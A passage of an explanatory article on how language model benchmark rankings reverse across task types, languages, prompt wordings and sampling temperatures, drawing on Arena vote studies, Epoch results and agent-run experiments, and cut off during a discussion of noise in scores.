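# Ranking Reversals Across Task Types in Language Model Benchmarks, and What a Single Score Hides

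## How benchmark results become a ranking, and what counts as a reversal

A language model produces text in response to text a user gives it, and the same model may write software, solve equations and draft letters. Developers and buyers compare models mostly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with rules for marking the answers. A leaderboard is a public list that ranks models by their marks. A model's place on such a list doesn't show how it ranks on every kind of task, because a model that leads on coding may come near the bottom on mathematics. A ranking reversal occurs when one model ranks above another on one kind of task and below it on a different kind.

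These rankings also matter outside research. Moritz Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes chief executives reciting to shareholders their company's score on MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on benchmark testing. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists procurement among the decisions that well-run tests can inform.

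### From answers to a score table

A benchmark is made up of test items, each a single question or problem. A model may attempt the same item several times. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls each attempt a trial. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published it as guidance for independent testers. Marking is simple when there is an answer key. For open-ended work such as an essay, testers often have a second language model grade the answer against a written rubric. The mean score is the average mark over all items, which is the percentage right if every item is marked either right or wrong.

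Benchmark items are grouped into task categories by the kind of work they require, such as coding, mathematics or writing. There is no natural number of categories, so researchers have to choose how finely to divide the items. MMLU spans 57 subjects, and Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, treat each one as a separate task. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted the prompts behind 135,634 user votes into 8 broad topics, then 53 narrower ones, then 400 very narrow ones. Narrower categories can reveal strengths that broader ones hide, but they contain fewer items, which makes their scores less reliable.

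A score table has one row per model and one column per category. The small example below uses fictitious models and numbers. Each figure is the percentage of items the model got right or, for writing, the percentage of its answers that a judge passed.

| Model | Coding | Maths | Writing | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 48 | 65 | 65 |
| B | 50 | 80 | 65 | 65 |
| C | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 |

Model A ranks first on coding and last on maths, while Model B ranks first on maths and last on coding. Model C has the highest mean score, although it leads only in writing, by one point.

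Every number in a table like this depends on two settings, the temperature and the seed. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the temperature controls how randomly it chooses among them. Near zero the model almost always takes the most likely word, and at higher settings it takes unlikely ones more often. The seed is the number that starts the random draws, so a new seed gives a new run of the same test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that even at a temperature of zero, answers still vary for other reasons, such as how a provider's computers batch requests.

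### From a score table to a ranking

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced the large benchmark HELM, reports a grid of results for each model and expresses doubt that any universal method of summarizing the grid could satisfy every preference. Ranking models still requires a single number for each one, called the aggregate score, which combines the model's results across all categories.

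The simplest aggregate is the mean of each row, which puts C first in the example. Equal weighting is a choice, though, and A would lead if coding counted for half. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes another aggregate, the mean win rate, which HELM uses to rank models over 16 core sets of tasks. A model's mean win rate is the share of rival models it beats in each category, averaged over the categories. Model C beats one of its two rivals on coding, one on maths and both on writing, so its mean win rate is two thirds. A and B get about 42% each, if their tie on writing counts as half a win. The calculation uses only the order of the models within each category, so winning by one point counts as much as winning by thirty.

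Some leaderboards have no answer key at all. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena and since January 2026 just Arena, users see answers from two models side by side and vote for one of them, declare a tie or reject both. The site turns the votes into something like the Elo ratings of chess players. An Elo rating is a score fitted to pairwise wins and losses so that the gap between two ratings predicts who wins. The usual formula for this, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the chance that model *i* beats model *j* as

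$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the two ratings. Equal ratings mean even odds, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The fitting procedure looks for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. One rating has to serve for every prompt a user might type, from a greeting to a proof. An analyst who wants to see categories must split up the votes first, as Jung and colleagues did when they worked out each model's win rate topic by topic. The result is a score table again, with win rates in the cells in place of marks.

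Rank correlation compares two rankings of the same models, and runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly opposite ones. There are two common versions. Spearman's rho works from how many places each model moves:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two places. (The formula needs a small correction when models tie.) Between coding and maths, A drops two places, B climbs two and C stays put, so the sum is 8 and rho is −1. Kendall's tau works from pairs of models instead. It is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch, and for A, B and C it comes to −1 as well. Where there are no ties, tau translates directly into a count of reversals: a tau of 0.6 between two categories means that one pair in five has switched.

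### When a gap changes sign

To find the reversals in the example, subtract one model's score from another's in each category.

| Gap | Coding | Maths | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | +32 | −32 | 0 |
| A minus C | +16 | −18 | −1 |
| B minus C | −16 | +14 | −1 |

A reversal is a change of sign along a row. Between coding and maths, all three rows change sign, so every pair of models reverses. C leads B by 16 points on coding and by only 1 on writing, but this is not a reversal because the order stays the same. A and B tie on writing, and a lead that becomes a tie is not a reversal either.

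For anyone choosing a model by its scores, only the change of sign matters. Given B and C to pick from, C is the better choice for coding and for writing, whatever the margin. For maths the better choice is B. (Margins do start to matter once price comes in. If B were cheaper, a buyer might accept it for writing, where it gives up one point, and refuse it for coding, where it gives up 16.)

Medical statisticians drew this distinction decades ago. In *Biometrics* in 1985, Gail and Simon used the term "qualitative or crossover interaction" for cases where one treatment is superior for some patients and the alternative is superior for others. They distinguished this from an effect that varies in size among patients but never in direction, which is usually less important clinically. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* (2005) uses the term more broadly, to include a treatment that helps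 one group and does nothing for another. That definition would make A's fading lead over B on writing a qualitative interaction. The stricter definition is more useful for choosing models, because a tie is no reason to switch.

The distinction matters for benchmarks for nearly the same reason it matters in the clinic. Dusseldorp, Doove and van Mechelen (2015), in *Quint*, note that doctors can give everyone the same treatment if it is best for everyone and only the benefit varies, but should give different patients different treatments if the order of the treatments reverses. Their software sorts patients by which of two treatments works better for them, with an optional third group for whom the difference is negligible. Tasks can be grouped the same way. In the choice between A and B, coding goes to A, maths goes to B, and writing goes in the third group.

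Plant breeders also see rankings reverse when they grow crop varieties in different conditions, and how much testing they need depends on whether this happens. *Genetic Dissection of Phosphorus Use Efficiency and Genotype-by-Environment Interaction in Maize* (2022) lists four patterns that varieties can show across environments: the gap between them stays constant, widens, narrows or crosses over. If there is no crossover, the ranking is the same everywhere, so trials in a few representative places are enough. Otherwise, breeders have to judge the varieties in all the environments they are breeding for. By the same reasoning, if language models never changed rank between tasks, one sound benchmark in any category would identify the best model for every purpose, and a single score would hide only the size of the gaps between models. When the ranking does reverse, a buyer has to check the scores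 for the task they need the model to do.

Another reason to care more about the sign of a gap than its size is that sizes are hard to compare between columns. If one model beats another by 60 to 50 on a hard test and by 95 to 90 on an easy one, its lead in points is twice as large on the hard test. But measured by the ratio of mistakes, its lead is larger on the easy test, where it makes half as many mistakes as its rival, compared with four fifths as many on the hard test. Which gap is larger therefore depends on the scale, but the sign stays the same under any rescaling of a column that keeps higher scores higher. Neuhof and Benjamini give differing scales as the reason comparisons across tasks usually go by rank, though they also recommend showing the scores next to the ranks, because ranks don't show how far apart the models are.

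### Apparent and true reversals

The scores in the table, treated as exact so far, contain noise. A model may answer the same question differently from run to run (run noise), and the test includes only a sample of the possible questions of its kind (question noise). A reversal is apparent if it shows up in the measured scores, and true if it would show up in the models' average scores over unlimited runs and questions.

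Neuhof and Benjamini's framework also separates the ranks that testers observe from the ranks that the true scores would give. It allows two models to have equal true scores, in which case each holds a range of ranks instead of one. Equal models can easily produce false reversals, because their measured scores seldom tie exactly and the one that appears to lead does so by chance. If two models are equal on both coding and maths, and the measurement errors in the two tests are independent, their measured order will differ between the tests about half the time.

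Rerunning the same tests is not enough to establish a true reversal. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in the first but not in the second. A reversal might therefore appear in every rerun of the same tests but vanish when someone writes new questions, in which case it doesn't meet the definition above.

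Suppose each test in the example has 100 items. C's lead on writing is then a single item, so it can't be relied on to appear in another run. A leads B by a net 32 items on one test and trails by a net 32 on another, so their reversal is much harder to attribute to chance.

That reversal is also a deep one. Reversals range in depth from two neighbours trading places to a model falling from first place to last. Neighbours tend to have close scores, so noise can easily swap them, and even a real swap matters little. A long fall is less likely to come from noise and matters more. Among 20 models there are 190 pairs. A swap between neighbours reverses one pair, while a fall from first to last reverses 19 if the other models keep their order. Even after that fall, Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.80 and Spearman's rho is 0.71, and most readers would take either figure for fairly strong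 agreement. The best model for one task can therefore be the worst for another even when the rank correlation is high.

This raises the questions of whether the reversals in published score tables are real or caused by noise, how common and how large they are among actual models, and what happens to them when results are combined into a single score. In the example, C has the highest mean, but it is the wrong choice for coding and maths, and its one-point lead on writing may be luck. It is also the only one of the three that never comes last, so a buyer who needs one model for everything might reasonably prefer it.

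## Recorded cases of models that lead on one task and trail on another

The best-documented cases come from the votes that LMArena users cast between April and July 2025. One team sorted these votes by topic, and another sorted the same votes mainly by language. Other cases come from a test of mathematical reasoning and from the strongest models of late 2026.

### Votes sorted by topic

Jung and colleagues built their topics from the prompts. A small language model wrote a short description of each prompt, a clustering program grouped similar descriptions, and a stronger model sorted those groups into the 53 mid-level topics. The researchers then corrected the result by hand, moving 13% of the groups. They computed every model's win rate within each topic, leaving out ties and adjusting for small numbers of votes, and used Spearman's rho to compare each topic's ranking with the overall one.

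Rho is easier to picture as a number of places. Rearranging the formula for it gives the typical (root-mean-square) distance a model moves between two rankings of *n* models:

$$\text{typical move}=\sqrt{\frac{(1-\rho)(n^2-1)}{6}}$$

The table applies this to the topics that agree most and least with the overall ranking, assuming that all 53 models enter each comparison.

| Topic | Rho with overall ranking | Typical move |
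|---|---|---|
| Applied engineering; home maintenance; servers and storage | over 0.93 | under 6 places |
| Simple queries and quick facts | 0.76 | 11 places |
| Web frontend | 0.70 | 12 places |
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 | 14 places |

Two unrelated rankings would give a typical move of about 22 places, so even data processing keeps a good deal of the overall order.

Some of this movement is noise. Small topics have unreliable win rates, which lower rho even if the models' true order is the same everywhere. Votes on trivial prompts can also be close to arbitrary, which might explain part of the low figure for simple queries. Over 1,000 prompts in the data were just greetings, and users still picked a winner in 79% of those comparisons.

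There is also an upward bias in rho, because each topic's votes count towards the overall ranking. This bias is strongest for the largest topics. The overall ranking is not a neutral standard either, since about 30% of the prompts concern software. Because rho here compares each topic with the overall ranking, two topics that each have a rho of 0.70 may agree with each other much less than that.

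The exact topic boundaries do not seem to matter much. The researchers repeated the sorting with different numbers of groups and checked which prompts landed in the topics that agreed most or least with the overall ranking. The repeats matched for 86% of prompts.

The most striking change in ranking is on data processing. The votes cover eight Claude models, made by Anthropic. None is in the overall top 20, but three are in the top five on data processing, so each climbed at least 16 places. They must have done worse on other topics to miss the overall top 20, so this is also a reversal between topics. Random error is unlikely to explain why three models from the same developer all climbed this far. The actual reason is less certain. The researchers asked a language model why users had preferred the winning answers, and it repeatedly cited correctness and precision with structured data. This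 is weak evidence, because a language model will nearly always supply a reason if asked.

MiniMax-M1, from the Chinese company MiniMax, is 19th overall and first in maths, where it won 138 votes and lost 30. Its win rate in maths is more than eight standard errors above its win rate on everything else. Chance could produce a gap of three or four standard errors somewhere among the 2,809 combinations of 53 models and 53 topics, but not a gap of eight.

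But votes measure more than mathematical skill. Jung and colleagues had two language models mark the answers to maths questions with a definite solution, and kept the 2,143 comparisons on which the markers agreed. When exactly one answer was right, users chose it only 74% of the time. When both were right, users still picked a winner in 56% of cases, apparently based on how the answers were explained. MiniMax-M1 gives concise, clearly structured answers, which probably won it some votes. But it also ranks fourth on accuracy, so most of its climb remains when models are ranked by correct answers instead of votes.

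The evidence for Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is much thinner, and its fall of 16 places on prompts about political and historical disputes could easily be luck. There were 1,158 of these prompts, each with two answers, or about 44 answers per model. Kimi K2 probably has fewer, because the version tested dates from 11 July 2025, close to the end of the voting. Jung and colleagues acknowledge the small sample. They also found that Kimi K2 took a side in about 30% of its comparisons, more often than any other model, but there is no sign that users generally punish side-taking. Across all models, answers that took a side won 54% of 81 votes against balanced answers.

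### The same votes sorted by language

Task type may not be what divides these voters most. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 decisive votes from the same release, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking to each group with at least 50 votes, where a group was a language, a language family, one of Arena's ten task labels, or a combination of a language or family with a task. This gave them 388 rankings to compare with the global one. Unlike raw win rates, Bradley–Terry ratings account for the strength of a model's opponents, which is useful here because Arena tends to pair models of similar rank.

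Grok 4, from xAI, shows the largest drop in rank of any case in this section. It ranks third globally but last of 52 models on Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic, Hausa and Somali.

Grok 4's last place in Afro-Asiatic languages is one of the hardest results to trust. The model came out on 9 July 2025 and the voting ended that month, so it can't have collected many votes in those languages. If a model has lost every vote in a group, lowering its rating always improves the fit, so the standard Bradley–Terry method finds no lowest value to stop at. The model ends up at or near the bottom whether it lost two votes or two hundred. Whether this happened to Grok 4 depends on its record in those languages, but last place alone doesn't show that users consistently disliked its Arabic.

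Many models in the smaller groups were never compared with each other. Moondra and colleagues give an example from creative writing in Italian, where voters preferred one of Meta's Llama 4 models to GPT-4.1 mini, and OpenAI's o3 to an Amazon model. Nobody compared a model from one pair with a model from the other, but the fitted ranking still puts all four in order. Ranking all 52 models requires estimating 51 rating gaps, and the smallest groups have only 50 votes.

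The five models at the top of the global ranking move an average of 5 to 14 places when ranked within a single language family. This is somewhat better evidence that language matters, because it doesn't depend on one model doing badly by chance in one family. Small families can still inflate the averages, though.

Moondra and colleagues argue that voters' preferences differ far more by language than by task. They measure the spread between the highest and lowest model ratings in a group of votes, which grows when voters agree about which model should win. They report that grouping votes by language widens this spread by two orders of magnitude, while rankings based on task alone look much like the global ranking. If they are right, knowing that a prompt is in Thai is more useful for predicting which model the user will prefer than knowing that it is about coding.

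There are several reasons to discount the size of this difference. Two groups can both have wide spreads and still rank the models in the same order, so a wide spread doesn't show a reversal. Small size alone also widens a group's spread, which may explain Grok 4's poor result, and many of the language groups are small. The researchers also tested each ranking on the votes they had used to fit it, which makes small groups look more predictable than they are. As a check, they grouped votes at random and by the hour they were cast, and these groups had smaller spreads. That suggests language has a real effect, but the check is reliable only to the extent that these groups matched the language groups in size.

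The ten task labels also divide work only roughly. They overlap, and several, such as "complexity" and "specificity", describe a quality of the prompt rather than a kind of work. Jung and colleagues found large changes in ranking when they divided the same votes into narrower topics. The two analyses are compatible, since rankings can change little across broad task labels but a lot on some narrow topics. Language may matter more than either.

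Moondra and colleagues report the share of decisive votes that "cancel out", meaning that each vote preferring one model to another is matched by a vote the other way. The abstract puts this share at nearly two thirds and the main text at 72.28%. Ordinary variation between votes could produce either figure, so neither is evidence of deep disagreement on its own. If the better model in a pair wins a share *p* of the votes, a share 2(1 − *p*) cancels out. At a win rate of 64%, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points, 72% of votes cancel out even if every group of users has the same preferences.

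The other figure is the chance that the top model beats the one in 50th place. Moondra and colleagues put it at 0.53, based on a gap of 50 Elo points on Arena's website in May 2026. But their conversion table uses powers of *e* instead of 10, which the Elo scale uses. The standard Elo formula gives 0.57. They also call the top 50 "statistically indistinguishable", which doesn't follow from a small gap, because about 200 votes between two models would be enough to tell a true win rate of 57% from an even contest. With this gap, though, a user would often prefer the lower-ranked model's answer.

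### The same theorems in different words

Models can also change rank when only the wording of a problem changes. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) took 50 mathematical theorems, had GPT-4o reword each in up to eight ways, and asked nine models whether each version was true. One kind of rewording reversed a comparison, so "√x ≥ 0" became "0 ≤ √x". Another replaced a term with its definition, so "prime" became "has exactly two positive divisors". GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had opposite weaknesses.

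| Rewording | GPT-4o error rate | Claude Sonnet 4.6 error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison turned round | 0% (joint 1st of 9) | 16.7% (7th) |
| Term replaced by its definition | 10% (7th) | 6% (3rd) |

Across all wordings combined, GPT-4o was right 94.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 93.2%. Anyone who saw only those totals would conclude the two models were about equally good at everything in the test.

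However, each theorem supplies at most one item of each kind, so no kind has more than 50 items. On definitions, the gap between 10% and 6% is therefore two items at most. Thomas and Thomas also compared the rankings for all 28 pairs of rewordings. Kendall's tau ran from 0.06 to 0.84, so between 8% and 47% of model pairs switched order, ignoring ties. The most extreme disagreements involve the two smallest kinds, which have 24 and 26 items, and they advise treating the effect as a qualitative signal rather than a precise ordering.

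They also found that mistakes in the test itself can cause false reversals, which more runs would not remove. They audited 15 items that had been reworded by changing logical connectives such as "if and only if", and 7 were no longer equivalent to the original theorem. A model that correctly called such a statement false lost a mark. They then used the same audit on MathCheck, another team's benchmark, and flagged faulty rewordings in 4 of its 129 groups of questions. Removing those four groups moved GPT-4o from second place to last among the four models they tested, because it had given the answers in the faulty key while other models had not.

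### The strongest models of late 2026

Most of the models in these studies are now old, but newer models also trade places. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and also calculates versions of it for particular fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Both were among the best models available at the time. GPT-6 Astra also set a record of 170 on the maths version, but on software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167, a strict reversal of their overall ranking.

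The lead is only three points, though, not much more than the variation in Epoch's own figures. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.1 an overall score of 166 in October, two points higher than in Lee's breakdown.

A separate test supports the idea that OpenAI's models are relatively weak at software engineering. GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 difficult tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks the newer GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%, but describes Astra as bad at software engineering. Two organizations using different tasks therefore found the same weakness in successive versions of the model, which is more persuasive than a larger gap on a single test would be.

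In GDPx, Google's Gemini 4 Neon ranks sixth overall but first in biology. Kan and colleagues think the likely reason is that the OpenAI and Anthropic models refuse more of the biology tasks on safety grounds. A refusal is as useless as a wrong answer to a biologist choosing a model, so the reversal matters for that choice, but it may be misleading as a measure of the models' knowledge of biology. The fields are also small, with an average of 19 tasks each.

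Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, which used 11 tasks, graders marked the models' work against the rubric they would use for an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work, such as graphic design. The researchers had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Dropping tasks that a model can already do makes sense when the aim is to find what AI still can't do, but it lowers that model's average and can hide its lead over other models.

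Epoch later ran a similar test on newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on the Capabilities Index. The index compares models with each other, so a lead on it doesn't show whether a model is good enough for a particular job.

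Two models can rank differently on the same assignment depending on what the graders look for. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, tested GPT-6 Astra on long assignments of the kind office workers do. Astra finished about 90 Elo points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which by the usual formula means winning about 63% of the time. Astra also scored higher on quality of analysis, but Sol still led every other model tested, including Astra, on quality of presentation. Someone who mainly needs slides for a client could therefore reasonably choose Sol, despite its lower overall score.

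### How far models move

Grok 4 comes closest to falling from first place to last, dropping from 3rd to 52nd, but the evidence for this is among the weakest. The large moves with good support are climbs to the top of the table, by the three Claude models on data processing (at least 16 places) and by MiniMax-M1 in maths (18 places). Reversals among the newest models are mostly between close rivals, apart from Gemini 4 Neon's rise from sixth to first in biology.

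Falls from first to last are probably rare, because these researchers had many chances to find them. The study by Jung and colleagues covers 2,809 combinations of model and topic, and the 388 rankings that Moondra and colleagues fitted contain up to 20,000 individual placings. Both teams were looking for misleading rankings and would have had good reason to report a model that led overall but came last on a well-sampled topic. High rank correlations alone wouldn't rule out such falls.

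The more likely mistake for a buyer who relies on an overall ranking is to miss a specialist model. In mid-2025, the model that Arena users liked best for maths was 19th in the overall ranking.

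## How temperature and random seeds change the order

The scores behind these reversals came from particular runs at particular settings, and other runs would have given somewhat different scores. Changing the seed or the temperature can change which model leads. A new seed only adds noise, which shrinks as testers average more runs. A new temperature changes the average itself, so if it reverses the order of two models, more runs at that temperature will not restore the original order.

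### How two runs of the same test come to differ

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token *i* and *T* is the temperature. Dividing by a small *T* widens the gaps between logits, which favours the leading token. If one token's logit is 1 higher than that of its only serious rival, the model picks it 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 84% at 0.6 and over 99% at 0.2. The formula is undefined at zero, so at that setting software always takes the token with the highest logit (greedy decoding). At other temperatures it draws a token at random according to these probabilities, and the seed determines the draws.

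A model computes each token from the text before it, so sampling one different token changes the probabilities of all later ones. This matters most for agents, which are models that work through a long task in many steps. Software called a scaffold gives the model tools, such as a command line, and returns their results to it. One different word can lead to a different command, and the output of that command can change how the model does the rest of the task.

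Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, traced this process in coding agents. In one task, the agent had to change how the web framework Django handles lists that run over several pages. Two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent guessed which file it needed, looked only there, and inserted its new code in a place that broke the file. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

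Both of those runs used a temperature of zero, so in theory they should have been identical throughout. Rounding probably caused the difference. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ + 1 gives 1. Computing a logit takes a very large number of additions, and their order depends on how the hardware divides up the work. It can also depend on the batch, the group of users' requests that a provider's computers process together. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two tokens have almost equal logits.

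Ayyagari (2026) suggests another possible cause in *Pinned and Still Unstable*. Many large models pass each token through only a few of their sub-networks, and the choice of sub-networks may depend on what else is in the batch. A tester who uses a commercial service can't control either the batch or the choice of sub-networks.

Greedy decoding therefore delays the split between runs but doesn't prevent it. For DeepSWE-preview, one of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, half of all pairs of runs had split by the 5th token at the recommended temperature. At temperature zero, half had split by the 56th token, which is still very early in a task that takes thousands of tokens.

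### Why averaging removes one effect and not the other

The score of model *A* in a single run at temperature *T* has two parts:

$$S_A=\mu_A(T)+\varepsilon$$

Model A's score on one run at temperature *T* is $\mu_A(T)+ε$, where $\mu_A(T)$ is its average score over unlimited runs at that temperature and ε is run noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the average of *k* independent runs has a standard deviation of σ/√*k*, so averaging ten runs cuts it by about two thirds. As testers add runs, the measured order of models A and B settles on the order of $\mu_A(T)$ and $\mu_B(T)$. A new seed changes only ε, but a new temperature changes μ and can reverse that order if it changes one model's μ much more than the other's.

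In a simplified case, a model takes a test of 100 questions, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong one, and answers each with a single token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it always gets a question right if the right answer has a probability of 60% at a temperature of 1, and never does if that probability is 45%.

| | Chance of the right answer at temperature 1 | Expected score at 1 | Score at 0 |
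|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% on 30 questions, 45% on 70 | 49.5 | 30 |
| Model B | 60% on 50 questions, 30% on 50 | 45 | 50 |

Model A leads at a temperature of 1 because the correct answer is often close to being its most likely one, and those cases count as wrong under greedy decoding. Neither order is due to sampling noise, so more runs at either temperature would only confirm the order there.

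The effect of temperature is harder to predict on long tasks, because choosing the most likely token at every step doesn't necessarily lead to the best solution. *SWT-Bench* (2024) reports that when GPT-4 wrote tests for software bugs, its scores tended to fall as the temperature rose from 0 to 0.7, but DeepSWE-preview does much better at a temperature of 1 than at 0.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies the same distinction to methods of reducing noise. Averaging over runs or fixing the seed doesn't change the expected score, but lowering the temperature does. Fixing the seed makes one lucky or unlucky draw repeatable, but no more representative. It also doesn't make a comparison between two models fairer, because the same seed applied to different probabilities produces unrelated text.

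### A reversal in 60,000 agent runs

The clearest evidence that temperature can reverse two models comes from the main experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that people reported in real software projects, where automated tests check whether the agent's code resolves the issue. They tested three models:

- Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized general model
- DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training in agentic coding
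- Devstral-2, a larger coding model from the French company Mistral

Each model ran in both nano-agent, a minimal scaffold the researchers wrote, and R2E-Gym, a fuller one that had been used to train DeepSWE-preview. In each scaffold, the models ran at their developers' recommended temperatures (0.6 for Qwen3-32B, 1.0 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.2 for Devstral-2) and again at zero. Each of the twelve settings had ten runs of 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

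The ten runs at each setting were set up identically, but their best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Most researchers run such a test once, so they could have reported the best score, the worst, or anything in between. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved over ten runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Scaffold | Model | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
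|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | Devstral-2 | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |
| R2E-Gym | DeepSWE-preview | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| R2E-Gym | Qwen3-32B | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| nano-agent | Devstral-2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| nano-agent | DeepSWE-preview | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| nano-agent | Qwen3-32B | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |

In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview beats Qwen3-32B by 10.5 points at the recommended temperatures but loses by 3.1 points at temperature zero. Run noise can't account for this reversal, because the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of about 0.7 points here. The lead is about sixteen standard errors and the deficit is about four.

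On the same scaffold, the order can also depend on the seed. At the recommended temperatures, Devstral-2 leads DeepSWE-preview by only half a point, which is less than one standard error even after ten runs. If half a point is the true gap, a tester who ran each model once would find DeepSWE-preview ahead about 40% of the time. Changing only the temperature, to zero, drops DeepSWE-preview from level with the leader to last of the three models, 16 points behind Devstral-2.

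In nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview's lead over Qwen3-32B shrinks from 15 points to 4 at temperature zero. The results differ between scaffolds mainly because Qwen3-32B solves 22.3% of tasks in R2E-Gym at that temperature but only 16.4% in nano-agent, while DeepSWE-preview does about equally badly in both.

Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps DeepSWE-preview solve problems. That may be right, but greedy decoding could also harm this model, for example by getting it stuck repeating itself. They tested only two temperatures per model, which isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. It is also unclear how far the effect extends to the leading models of late 2026, which are much stronger than these three.

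For someone who plans to use one of these models at its recommended temperature, the ranking at that temperature is the more relevant one. Testing every model at temperature zero isn't necessarily fairer, because the same setting can suit one model and severely weaken another. Temperature zero also didn't produce the repeatable results that testers usually want from it. In all six pairs of settings, the standard deviation between runs was at least as large at zero as at the recommended temperature. At zero, the share of R2E-Gym tasks that Devstral-2 solved at least once in five attempts was 24.9 percentage points higher than the share it solved in one attempt, which would be impossible if its answers never varied.

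### Run noise and question noise

Ten runs on the same 500 tasks can't show what would happen on 500 different ones. Wang separates the two kinds of noise with a standard identity, the law of total variance. If *A*(*x*, ε) is the model's mark on question *x* with random draws ε, then

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{x,\varepsilon}[A]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathrm{E}_\varepsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{question noise}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\varepsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{run noise}}$$

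Question noise is how much the model's average mark on a question, taken over many runs, differs between questions. Run noise is how much the marks on a single question vary between runs, averaged over all the questions.

Two models can both score 50% but have entirely different sources of variance. One always answers the same half of the questions correctly and always misses the rest, so all of its variance is question noise. The other has an even chance of answering each question correctly on every run, so all of its variance is run noise. The total variance is 0.25 for both, because the variance of right-or-wrong marks depends only on the average score.

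For a ranking, the noise in the gap between two models matters more than the noise in either score. The identity holds for the gap too:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\varepsilon}[A-B]=\mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathrm{E}_\varepsilon[A-B]\big]+\mathrm{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\varepsilon[A-B]\big]$$

If both models answer the same questions, much of the question noise cancels out of the gap between their scores, because models of similar ability tend to miss the same questions. A hard set of questions lowers both scores by roughly the same amount. Run noise doesn't cancel, because the two models' random draws are independent, so the gap's variance includes both models' run variances.

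Wang measured these quantities across more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that run noise usually makes up most of the noise in the gap. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the standard error from the questions is typically less than half the standard error from the runs. Averaging over runs therefore removes most of the noise in many comparisons. All these benchmarks mark answers for correctness, so the pattern may not hold for essays or user votes.

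On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, Wang found that the total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2, but most of it came from differences between runs at 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2. At a low temperature a model gives nearly the same answer each time, so its score depends more on which questions are in the test, and rerunning can't reduce the noise from that choice. A tester who can do many runs will therefore usually get a more precise comparison at an ordinary temperature than at a very low one.

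Wang also gives a rule of thumb for the total noise when each model answers each question once. For many benchmarks, the standard error of the gap between two models of similar ability is about

$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

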